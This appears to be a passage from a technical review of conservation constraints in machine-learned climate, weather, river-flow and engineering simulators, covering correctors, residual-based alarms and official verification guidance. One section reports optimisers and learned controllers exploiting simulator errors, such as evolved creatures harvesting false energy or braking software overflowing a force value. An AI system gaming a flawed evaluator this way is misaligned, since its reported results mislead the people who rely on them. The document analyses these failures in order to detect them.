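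The constraint made no consistent difference in two other tests. In one, the ocean was 4 degrees warmer while carbon dioxide followed its historical path. The emulator with both remedies reproduced SHiELD's pattern of warming with an RMSE of only 0.22 degrees, mainly because of the new data. In the other, carbon dioxide stayed at its 1979 level while ocean temperatures followed observations. An older emulator trained only on historical simulations warmed by just 0.3 degrees between 1980 and 2020, but the new one followed SHiELD closely.

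Clark and colleagues trained each configuration just twice, but they drew only conclusions that seemed to hold in both runs. The bigger limitation is that their remedy requires a physics-based simulator. Nobody can observe the real atmosphere with today's ocean and 16 times the carbon dioxide, so observations alone can't provide the training data.

### An error moved into the rainfall

The same experiments showed that a corrector can turn one error into another. When carbon dioxide quadrupled, ACE2-SOM's global rainfall immediately dropped by almost 1 mm a day, about a third of the normal amount. The drop in SHiELD was roughly a tenth as large.

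Clark and colleagues traced most of the drop to the water corrector, which sets rainfall to evaporation minus the increase in water vapour. The emulated air moistened far too quickly, while evaporation increased only modestly. If evaporation is 3 mm a day and vapour increases by 1 mm a day, the corrector allows only 2 mm of rain. The corrector therefore balanced the water budget by reducing rainfall, although the original error was in the humidity.

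The result could easily be mistaken for correct physics, because rainfall should decrease at first. ACE2-SOM would have passed a test that checked only the direction of the change and whether the water budget closed. A map of evaporation would have revealed a problem, because over most of the ocean, evaporation increased in ACE2-SOM during the first week but decreased in SHiELD.

The new emulators trained without the additional data had a milder form of the same error. Those trained with it matched SHiELD's rainfall, because their humidity no longer jumped and the corrector made only small adjustments.

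### A different climate in year 506

Conserving air, water and energy also doesn't guarantee a stable climate. Clark and colleagues ran the emulator with both remedies for 1,000 years at each of four carbon dioxide levels. Three runs were stable, but in year 506 of the fourth, the north–south wind in the stratosphere fluctuated, and within a year the stratosphere had lost almost all its water. The global average near-surface temperature then rose by 1.6 degrees in about eight years.

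None of this has to violate conservation. The stratosphere holds so little water that losing it hardly changes the global total. Warming the air by 1.6 degrees over eight years, and moistening it, takes only about 0.09 watts per square metre, so a small error in the predicted energy flows could supply the energy. The constraint would then make the air's temperature agree with the incorrect flows.

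The cause is still unknown. Tests of the other configurations suggest that neither the new data nor the energy constraint was mainly responsible. The older ACE2-SOM, which had no energy constraint, completed 1,000-year runs at all four levels without such a jump.

### The river-flow debate

Hydrologists have argued about conservation constraints for several years, and they can compare their models with measurements from hundreds of rivers. These models predict a river's daily flow from the weather over its catchment, the area that drains into it. One of the most accurate is the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a sequence of days and carries information from each day to the next. An ordinary LSTM doesn't keep track of water, so it can predict more flow than the rain and stored water could supply.

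Hoedt and colleagues introduced a mass-conserving LSTM in 2021, after Nearing, Kratzert and colleagues described an earlier version in *A Deep Learning Architecture for Conservative Dynamical Systems* (2020). The network adds each day's rainfall to a set of internal stores, moves water between them and releases some of it. Most of the released water becomes river flow, and the rest represents unmeasured losses such as evaporation.

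The hydrologist Keith Beven argued in 2020 that forcing a network to conserve water might not help, because measurements of rain and river flow don't balance. An unconstrained network can learn that a dataset usually overestimates rain in a particular region and correct for it. Beven suggested that this freedom might explain why neural networks do better than traditional models, which must conserve water.

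*On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process* (Frame, Kratzert and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea on about 530 US catchments. The study used two rainfall datasets, Daymet and NLDAS, whose long-term totals disagree, so at least one must be biased. The results suggest that Daymet overestimates rainfall in the eastern half of the country. The table shows the median skill of an ordinary LSTM, a mass-conserving LSTM and SAC-SMA, a traditional model. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average flow.

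| Rainfall data | Ordinary LSTM | Mass-conserving LSTM | SAC-SMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daymet | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| NLDAS | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

With Daymet, the constraint reduced skill by 0.01, while the ordinary LSTM outperformed the traditional model by 0.12. Frame and colleagues conclude that strict conservation can reduce skill, as Beven suspected, but that it explains only a small part of the traditional model's disadvantage. Most of it must come from the model's other assumptions about how water moves through a catchment.

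The evidence that enforcing conservation makes predictions worse is weak. The loss of 0.01 is within the uncertainty of the medians. On a second score, which combines correlation, average flow and variability, the ordinary LSTM did better in 323 catchments and the constrained one in 208 with Daymet, but the constrained LSTM did better with NLDAS, by 282 catchments to 249.

The share of the gap that the constraint accounts for also depends on the measure. Frame and colleagues calculated how much information each model's predictions contain about the observed flows. With Daymet, the figures were 0.40 for the ordinary LSTM, 0.37 for the constrained one and 0.33 for SAC-SMA, so the constraint accounts for roughly two-fifths of the gap between the ordinary LSTM and SAC-SMA.

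The ordinary LSTM did better with Daymet than with NLDAS, even though Daymet's totals are probably less accurate. Daymet seems to contain more information about when and where rain falls, and the network learned to compensate for the bias. The constrained LSTM could compensate too, by sending surplus rain to the unmeasured losses. It would have had more trouble with a dataset that recorded too little rain, since it has no unmeasured source of water.

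In *Role of the water balance constraint in the long short-term memory network*, Li and Zhao (2024) found much larger benefits when data were scarce. Frame and colleagues had trained one network on all the catchments, with nine years of data from each. Li and Zhao trained a separate network for each catchment, using one to 15 years of data. They also tested EXP-HYDRO, a simple traditional model with one store for snow and one for other water. The table shows the median of the second score, for which 1 is again perfect.

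| Training data | Ordinary LSTM | Mass-conserving LSTM | EXP-HYDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.034 | 0.457 | 0.530 |
| 3 years | 0.493 | 0.580 | 0.605 |
| 6 years | 0.606 | 0.633 | 0.626 |
| 15 years | 0.676 | 0.679 | 0.631 |
| 6 dry years, tested on wet years | 0.446 | 0.515 | 0.590 |
| 6 wet years, tested on dry years | 0.538 | 0.576 | 0.489 |

With one year of training data, the ordinary LSTM was nearly useless, while the constrained one had some skill. With 15 years, the difference almost disappeared, because the ordinary network had learned from the data what the constraint would have supplied. The constraint also made results less dependent on the random starting weights. With three years of data, the constrained network's results varied less in 450 of the 531 catchments.

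Besides lacking the constraint, the ordinary LSTM had more internal units and was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. The extra units and dropout may have affected the size of the gap when data were scarce.

The last two rows show results for conditions outside the training data. The constrained LSTM did better than the ordinary one in both directions. But EXP-HYDRO was the best of the three when fitted to dry years and tested on wet ones, and the worst when fitted to wet years and tested on dry ones. EXP-HYDRO and the constrained LSTM both conserve water, so their other assumptions must explain the difference between them.

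Li and Zhao (2024) added tests of statistical significance in a later paper, *Robustness of the long short-term memory network in rainfall-runoff prediction*. The constrained LSTM was significantly better in 55 percent of catchments with three years of data and in 37 percent with nine years. They also cite a 2024 study by Wi and Steinschneider in which the constraint improved a network trained on many catchments together. In their first paper, however, Li and Zhao cite evidence that the constraint can reduce skill in extreme events.

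These findings are compatible with those of Frame and colleagues. The constraint can help a lot when training data are scarce, even if the rainfall data are biased, but when training data are abundant it adds little and biased rainfall may make it reduce accuracy. Li and Zhao used Daymet, which Frame and colleagues think overestimates rainfall.

### When a constraint helps

The simplest corrector, which adds the same amount to every cell, shows what determines the benefit. Let m be the average error of the network's prediction, and let s² be the mean squared error that would remain if that average error were zero. Let b be the average error in the total that the corrector enforces. The mean squared error is then

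before correction: s² + m²

after correction: s² + b²

The correction helps only if b is smaller in magnitude than m. The correction itself doesn't change s, which contains all the errors in location, such as a misplaced storm. If the corrector is part of training, s can change, as the drizzle in FuXi did, but it won't necessarily shrink.

A long rollout gives m time to grow. The network described earlier adds 0.0025 hPa of air at every step, so m reaches 0.1 hPa after ten days and 3.65 hPa after a year. If s is 6 hPa at both times, removing m makes no noticeable difference after ten days but reduces the RMSE by 15 percent after a year. Frame and colleagues make a similar point about water. They found little use for strict conservation in predicting a single river, but they consider it essential in a model of the whole Earth, where small unexplained losses could eventually drain the water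 cycle.

The size of b depends on the inputs to the budget. The corrector for dry air needs only the starting mass, which is usually well known. The correctors for water and energy rely on flows that the network predicts, or on measurements that may be biased. In ACE2-SOM, the rainfall total that the corrector enforced was wrong by most of a millimetre a day.

The enforced law also has to be the one that the target system obeys. SHiELD's energy budget doesn't close, and its atmosphere gains 1.13 watts per square metre from no known source, so Clark and colleagues built the same heating into their constraint. Enforcing a perfectly closed budget would have made the emulator follow the true law more closely but imitate SHiELD less accurately, because the corrector would have removed about 36 million joules per square metre each year compared with SHiELD. That is enough to cool the air by more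 than 3 degrees if nothing else responded.

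## When does a physical violation become a safety problem?

A physical violation becomes a safety problem when it could lead someone to a harmful decision before anyone notices the error. This can happen if the user relies on a quantity that the accuracy score didn't test, or if nobody knows the right answer. It can also happen if an optimiser searches the simulator for the best result and picks one that looks good only because of an error. In everyday weather forecasting, where forecasts are soon checked against the real weather, there is little evidence that small conservation errors do harm.

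### Quantities that the score doesn't test

People usually act on a number calculated from a forecast, such as the force of the wind on a crane, and rarely on the forecast's average error. That force grows with the square of the wind speed. For the storm Poly, the regional model Bris had a lower RMSE than the conventional model but put the strongest wind near the ground at 23.5 m/s instead of 26.4. An engineer who used Bris's figure would underestimate the greatest force by 21 percent.

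Errors can also grow when one program passes its output to another. Suppose an emergency planner uses forecast winds to calculate where smoke from a fire will go. The winds converge in one place at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per second, but the forecast lacks the rising air that should carry the surplus away. If this lasts for a day, the calculated smoke becomes e^0.864, or about 2.4, times as concentrated for no physical reason. A smoke program can avoid the error by calculating the vertical motion itself, but only if its developers know that the forecast's vertical motion is unreliable.

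In both examples, an inaccurate number causes the harm, and a user who tested the strongest winds or the smoke directly would find the error without a physical check. A separate requirement for physical consistency is still useful because developers can't foresee everything users will calculate.

Improving predictions of one quantity can also make predictions of another worse. Jabbary and Ghanavati (2026), in *NeuroForge*, trained networks to predict the flow of air around airfoils, the cross-sections of wings. Dropping the physics penalty from training cut the squared error in the main velocity component from 3.5 to 2.0 but doubled the squared error in the pressure on the airfoil's surface. Someone who scored only the surrounding flow would have dropped the penalty without noticing the larger pressure error. The version without the penalty ranked airfoils by lift and drag slightly better,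 so which version is safer depends on what the designer needs.

### Simulations with no known answer

A climate scientist who simulates the year 2100 can't compare the result with observations. *Recommendations for Comprehensive and Independent Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Earth System Models* (Ullrich, Barnes and colleagues, 2024) argues that climate models can go beyond the observed range mainly because they obey physical laws. If a learned model doesn't have those laws built in, its developers need to show that it follows them anyway.

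A budget check is one of the few tests that still work here, because it needs no observations of the future. The false heating in ACE2-SOM was visible in the emulator's own energy flows, so Clark and colleagues could have found it without a physics-based simulation for comparison.

Ullrich and colleagues propose another such test, which disturbs the air at a single grid point and measures how far the effect spreads. The effect should travel no faster than sound, which covers about 7,300 km in a six-hour step, and a puff of smoke should move no faster than the strongest wind. Conventional models' numerical methods build in this limit, but a network that processes the whole globe at once could break it.

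SFNO, a learned weather model, produced a realistic large-scale wave when started from an artificial atmosphere that was the same at every longitude. But the outlines of continents and mountains quickly appeared in many of the fields, because the model had learned the Earth's geography from its training data. A scientist therefore couldn't use it to study how the atmosphere would behave without mountains.

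Conserving mass and energy does little to constrain some of the most important predictions. Ullrich and colleagues point out that it doesn't usefully narrow the range of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide.

### How optimisers exploit a simulator's errors

An optimiser is a program that tries many designs or actions and keeps the ones that score best. If a simulator supplies the scores, the optimiser tends to pick designs that the simulator scores too highly. Suppose 1,000 wings all have the same drag, and a simulator predicts the drag of each with a random error, typically 1 percent. The wing that looks best will seem about 3.2 percent better than average, entirely because of the simulator's error.

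Real searches can do much worse because they leave the range of the training data. *Deep Generative Prior for First Order Inverse Optimization* (2025) writes the true result for a design a as

F(a) = F_θ(a) + Δ(a)

where F_θ(a) is the learned model's prediction and Δ(a) is its error. A design that brings the prediction to its target brings the true result there only if Δ(a) is small. Training makes Δ small for designs like those in the data, but it doesn't control Δ elsewhere.

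The problem is older than learned simulators. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects cases from researchers who evolve designs by keeping and varying the most successful ones. In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures to swim in a simulator that used simple forward time steps. Such steps add false energy to an oscillation, and an oscillation ten times as fast gains a hundred times as much per step. Some of the creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, and the false energy drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

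In a later experiment with soft robots, the simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells and sank into the ground between steps. The simulator then pushed them out, adding energy that moved them along. Checking the energy budget would probably have exposed both faults.

Other cases involved more dangerous designs or repeated failures. Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and it quickly achieved nearly perfect scores by applying a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded a force of zero. When another group searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon, the program put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their energy model, but the next search produced a result that violated a different physical law.

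Learned simulators have similar weaknesses. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller inside a learned model of the video game Doom. The controller found a way of moving that stopped the monsters' fireballs from forming, which is impossible in the real game. It could read the model's internal state, which made such errors easier for it to find.

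In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) improved a world model for a humanoid robot by training policies to exploit errors in the model or its reward, running those policies on the real robot, and adding the recordings to the training data. They repeated this seven times, which supplied 4.4 of the 20.9 hours of data. The final policy worked on the real robot without further training. Developers can therefore repair a world model well enough for a particular task, but they have to run the faulty policies on real hardware to do it.

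In engineering design, the error in the chosen design can be much larger than the model's average error. *ShapeBench* (2026) compares NeuralFoil, a learned model of airfoils, with XFOIL, a conventional program. NeuralFoil's average drag error is as low as 0.37 percent in smooth flow and 2 percent in stalled flow. But when an optimiser searched for the highest lift-to-drag ratio, the two programs' results differed by about 9 percent on the winning design and by up to 18 percent on some others it tried. Dividing one prediction by another magnifies errors, and the search also reached the edge of NeuralFoil's reliable range.

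A model can be accurate on test data and still predict that a design meets its target when a conventional solver shows that it doesn't. *HFORD* (2026), which covers the design of tiny coils for microchips, calls this an "optimization illusion". In *Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design* (2026), the search found good designs most often when the researchers removed all errors in judging each round's best design.

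Such gaps can also have causes other than exploitation. In *Flow-Corrected Shape Optimization* (2026), a learned model predicted a 30 percent reduction in drag for cars, but a conventional simulation showed only 17 percent. The learned model predicted only the drag from pressure, while the conventional simulation also included friction.

Designers can keep the search close to familiar designs. *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* (2026) does this by requiring a minimum confidence score from the learned model. Without that limit, the predicted objective, which the search minimizes, was 17 percent lower for a short landing, but the confidence score fell almost to zero. *Inverse Modeling for Laser Pulse Shape Design in Inertial Confinement Fusion* (2026) combines a physics penalty with a term that keeps new laser pulses similar to known ones. Without the similarity term,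 the network didn't learn to produce physically viable pulses, even with the physics penalty.

A model can conserve energy and still be exploited. A molecular model that takes its forces from an energy function conserves energy even if that function has a "hole", a false low-energy state in which the atoms are impossibly arranged. *Global properties of the energy landscape* (2025) found many unphysical low-energy structures in all the learned potentials it tested. These structures were more common in models trained on additional data from the same molecules.

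Whether a hole (a region where the model gives unphysical arrangements a falsely low energy) matters depends on how people use the model. In *Benchmarking empirical and machine-learned interatomic potentials using phase diagram predictions for Lead* (2026), a program searching for stable structures often left a few atoms impossibly close together, only 1.3 to 1.7 Å apart. Simulations that sampled the possible arrangements at random never reached these holes, so the holes did not affect the calculated melting and other phase changes.

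*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the real environment would reverse the order. The paper proves that this essentially always happens when the set of policies is large. For a looser definition of exploitability, it derives a safe horizon within which planning can avoid exploitation. A wrong ranking isn't necessarily dangerous, since both policies may be harmless. But it means that a good average score can't guarantee that the policy an optimiser selects is safe.

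### Conservation residuals as alarms

A program can calculate a residual without the correct answer, so it can check every prediction as it is made and raise an alarm if the residual is large. Jabbary and Ghanavati tested this on airflow, using a residual that combines the continuity and momentum equations. The table shows the rank correlation between the residual, averaged over a whole prediction, and the prediction's actual error. A correlation of 1 would mean that the residual ranked the predictions perfectly, and 0 would mean no relation.

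| Network | Test cases | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Geo-FNO | Familiar airfoil flows | 0.40 |
| Geo-FNO | Airfoils at unfamiliar Reynolds numbers (in effect, flow speeds) | 0.75 |
| Geo-FNO | Airfoils at unfamiliar angles to the flow | 0.31 |
| Transolver | Familiar airfoil flows | 0.61 |
| MeshGraphNet | Familiar airfoil flows | 0.85 |
| FNO | Smooth flow around blunt bodies larger than those in training | 0.77 |

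The residual was informative for every network, but more so for some than for others. For the Geo-FNO, it was least informative at unfamiliar angles. MeshGraphNet's figure is high partly because its errors vary widely, which makes them easier to rank.

A randomly chosen prediction from the worst tenth has a larger residual than one from the rest about 87 percent of the time. Discarding the tenth of predictions with the largest residuals achieved 67 percent of the error reduction that perfect knowledge of the errors would have allowed. Also using the disagreement among five separately trained networks raised this to 91 percent. The residual check took about a millisecond, a corrected prediction almost four seconds, and running five networks about ten seconds.

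The check also detected an unfamiliar shape. When the researchers gave a cylinder to a network trained on airfoils, the scaled residual far from the body was about seven times as large as for well-predicted airfoils.

But an alarm of this kind can miss an obvious error. A prediction of air flowing in a straight line at constant speed has a residual of exactly zero, even if the air passes through a wing. The prediction satisfies the equations at every point but is wrong at the wing's surface, which the main residual does not cover.

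The opposite problem is that the correct solution has a residual too. The grid is coarse and the residual uses a simplified treatment of turbulence, so even the reference solution doesn't satisfy the monitored equations exactly. Near that solution, the residual is approximately

r = r* + Le

where r* is the reference solution's own residual, e is the prediction's error, and L describes how the equations respond to small errors. Suppose that r* is zero and L multiplies one pattern of error by 1 and another by 0.01. A residual of 0.01 could then mean an error of 0.01 in the first pattern or of 1 in the second.

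Jabbary and Ghanavati found that the residual can rise while a prediction improves. Over three runs of a learned correction step, the squared error in one velocity component fell from 3.92 to 2.29, but the residual rose from 0.11 to 0.54. An alarm based on the residual would have wrongly signaled that the prediction was getting worse. Within a single prediction, the residual's rank correlation with the error from cell to cell was only about 0.2, so their claim that it shows "where" a prediction is wrong overstates their evidence. The residual is better at identifying which predictions to distrust.

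### How to set the alarm's threshold

A fixed limit on the residual is often a poor choice. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, point out that measurement noise raises the residual even in a healthy system, so a fault has to exceed the noise to trigger the alarm. They instead split recordings from a reference system and the system under test into 32 blocks each, and tested statistically whether the residuals were larger in the system under test.

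Researchers introduced 15 faults into conventional simulators used to train AI agents. Without added noise, the method identified the violated constraint every time and raised no false alarms. A standard statistical test did almost as well with the same residuals, so the benefit came mainly from having a list of physical constraints to check. A general comparison of the two systems also detected every fault, but it couldn't identify which constraint had failed.

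Another approach is conformal calibration, which sets the limit from past cases. If a developer sorts the residuals of 100 past cases and sets the limit at the 91st smallest, new cases of the same kind will exceed it at most 10 percent of the time on average. *Calibrated Physics-Informed Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses residuals this way and needs no correct solutions. But the guarantee covers only the size of the residual, and *A Conformal Prediction Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) notes that residuals don't provide a statistically meaningful bound on the error itself.

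Bounding the error requires some cases with known answers. Jabbary and Ghanavati used 100 such cases to calibrate error bands for pressure, meant to contain the correct value 90 percent of the time. On other cases, the bands contained it 90.2 percent of the time. The guarantee applies only if new cases resemble the calibration cases, although in their tests the bands for a simpler network also remained reliable at unfamiliar speeds and angles.

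For a climate emulator, the alarm also has to average over time. Suppose the energy residual varies randomly by about 20 watts per square metre from one six-hour step to the next, roughly as it does in ERA5. A steady false heating of 5 watts per square metre would be undetectable in any single step. Averaging over 144 steps, or 36 days, reduces the random variation to 20/√144, or about 1.7 watts per square metre. The false heating is then three times as large as the noise, although a fault that lasts only a week could still go undetected.

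### How a corrector silences the alarm

A corrector closes its budget at every step, so an alarm that checks the budget after correction never goes off, whatever the network predicted. In ACE2-SOM, the water budget closed even while the corrector was cutting global rainfall by almost 1 mm a day. Similarly, a thermostat can hold simulated water at the right average temperature while faulty forces keep heating it.

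The obvious remedy is to monitor the size of the correction. If the network predicts 3.2 mm of rain and the corrector changes it to 2.9 mm, the program can record the 0.3 mm difference, which would otherwise be lost.

The size of the correction can be uninformative if the corrector was active during training. A corrector that adds the same amount to every cell gives the same final result whether the network's output was right or 0.3 too high everywhere. Training scores only the final result, so it doesn't penalise this uniform error, and a network that works well may need a large correction every day. A corrector that multiplies rainfall by a ratio causes the same problem, because it cancels any overall scaling of the network's rainfall. Developers therefore need to measure how large the corrections normally are and look for unusual ones. They can also monitor quantities that the corrector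 doesn't change, such as evaporation.

A correction can also invalidate error bands calibrated before it was applied. In a small test by Jabbary and Ghanavati, with 15 cases for calibration and 15 for testing, the original bands contained the correct pressure 86 percent of the time. After a learned correction increased the pressure error, that figure fell to 78 percent. Recalibrating the bands on the corrected output raised it to 83 percent.

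### Why many violations do no harm

Weather services use learned models because they forecast well. EGU's *Verification, diagnostic, and interpretability of AI models for weather forecasting* (2026) describes them as part of operational forecasting and more accurate than conventional models on measures such as RMSE, though researchers are still assessing their weaknesses. Slides by Véronique Bouchet report that learned models generally predicted storm tracks better than conventional ones. If a service rejected such a model because its total mass of air drifts, its storm-track forecasts could be less accurate, and it could warn the wrong towns.

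Drift alone does not make a forecast unsafe. Conventional weather models also drift, and forecasters have relied on them for decades. ECMWF's IFS, for example, loses energy faster than GraphCast does.

The size of a violation is also a poor guide to its effect on a decision. The sea rises by about 1 cm for each hPa that the air pressure falls. GraphCast loses enough air in ten days to lower the average pressure by 0.3 hPa, which would raise a calculated storm surge by 3 mm. The wind-driven part of a surge grows roughly with the square of the wind speed, so a forecast with winds 10 percent too weak would underestimate a 2-metre wind-driven surge by about 38 cm. That error could leave people in danger, whereas 3 mm would not change an evacuation plan.

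Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael provide further evidence that exact physics isn't always necessary. They trained a learned model of a two-link pendulum with a penalty for breaking exact physical constraints. The penalty reduced the violations but didn't improve long predictions. In a separate experiment, they guided an agent's training with an energy formula, and the agent learned about equally well when the formula used masses that were wrong by up to 100 percent.

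The evidence is mixed. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026) describes a world model that learned an internal quantity resembling energy from videos of a pendulum. The quantity stayed nearly constant while the model received new images but drifted when the model predicted without them. Correcting the drift improved predictions in every version trained on a frictionless pendulum.

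The case for treating physical consistency as a safety property is therefore strongest where an optimiser chooses the outcome or nobody can check the answer. For a daily forecast, testing the predicted winds and rainfall that trigger warnings is more useful than testing the global budget. Even the exploitation cases come from simulations and controlled tests, so they are evidence of how harm could happen but don't establish how often it does.

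### What official guidance asks for

Ullrich and colleagues give the most specific list of physical tests for learned climate models. Their basic checks are that the model conserves global mass, never produces negative amounts of substances such as water vapour, and doesn't let air near the ground hold more vapour than it physically can. They also suggest checking that each degree of warming increases water vapour by about 7 percent and global rainfall by 1 to 2 percent.

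The list has no pass marks and no separate test for energy conservation. Ullrich and colleagues note that most physics-based climate models explicitly conserve only mass and, to a lesser degree, energy. They recommend that an independent organisation run regular comparisons and that developers publish all the results, so that nobody can pick only the favourable ones.

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, says rigorous verification is essential before AI products go into operational use, but its expert bodies are still developing the methods. WMO's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* describes a planned comparison of AI and physics-based forecasts that will include physical consistency checks, extreme events and tropical cyclones. The results are meant to support future verification standards.

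ECMWF's *Ethical ML*, which covers compliance with the European Union's AI Act in weather and climate forecasting, divides its requirements into mandatory, recommended and optional. It treats trustworthy data as the foundation of a trustworthy model. Such data can't be enough for physical consistency, because even the ERA5 reanalysis doesn't close its own budgets.

Engineering guidance tends to let the people running a project choose the test. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) sets uniform practices for designing and using simulations, but each programme or project defines its own acceptance criteria, which a NASA technical authority must approve. So whether a simulator must close its energy budget before NASA accepts it depends on the project.

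A subcommittee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers is working on a framework for judging the credibility of machine-learned models. *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited* explains that one difficulty is making it broad enough for many fields but still useful in each. For example, a rule that total energy must stay constant suits an isolated box of water but not the atmosphere.

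A handbook from ECSS (2024), the European body for space standards, describes a "safety cage" for machine learning in space systems. The handbook distinguishes warning states from catastrophic ones and includes an example design with processes running in parallel. Such a system could monitor a conservation residual among other signals, but engineers would still have to decide how large a residual should trigger a warning and how the system should respond.
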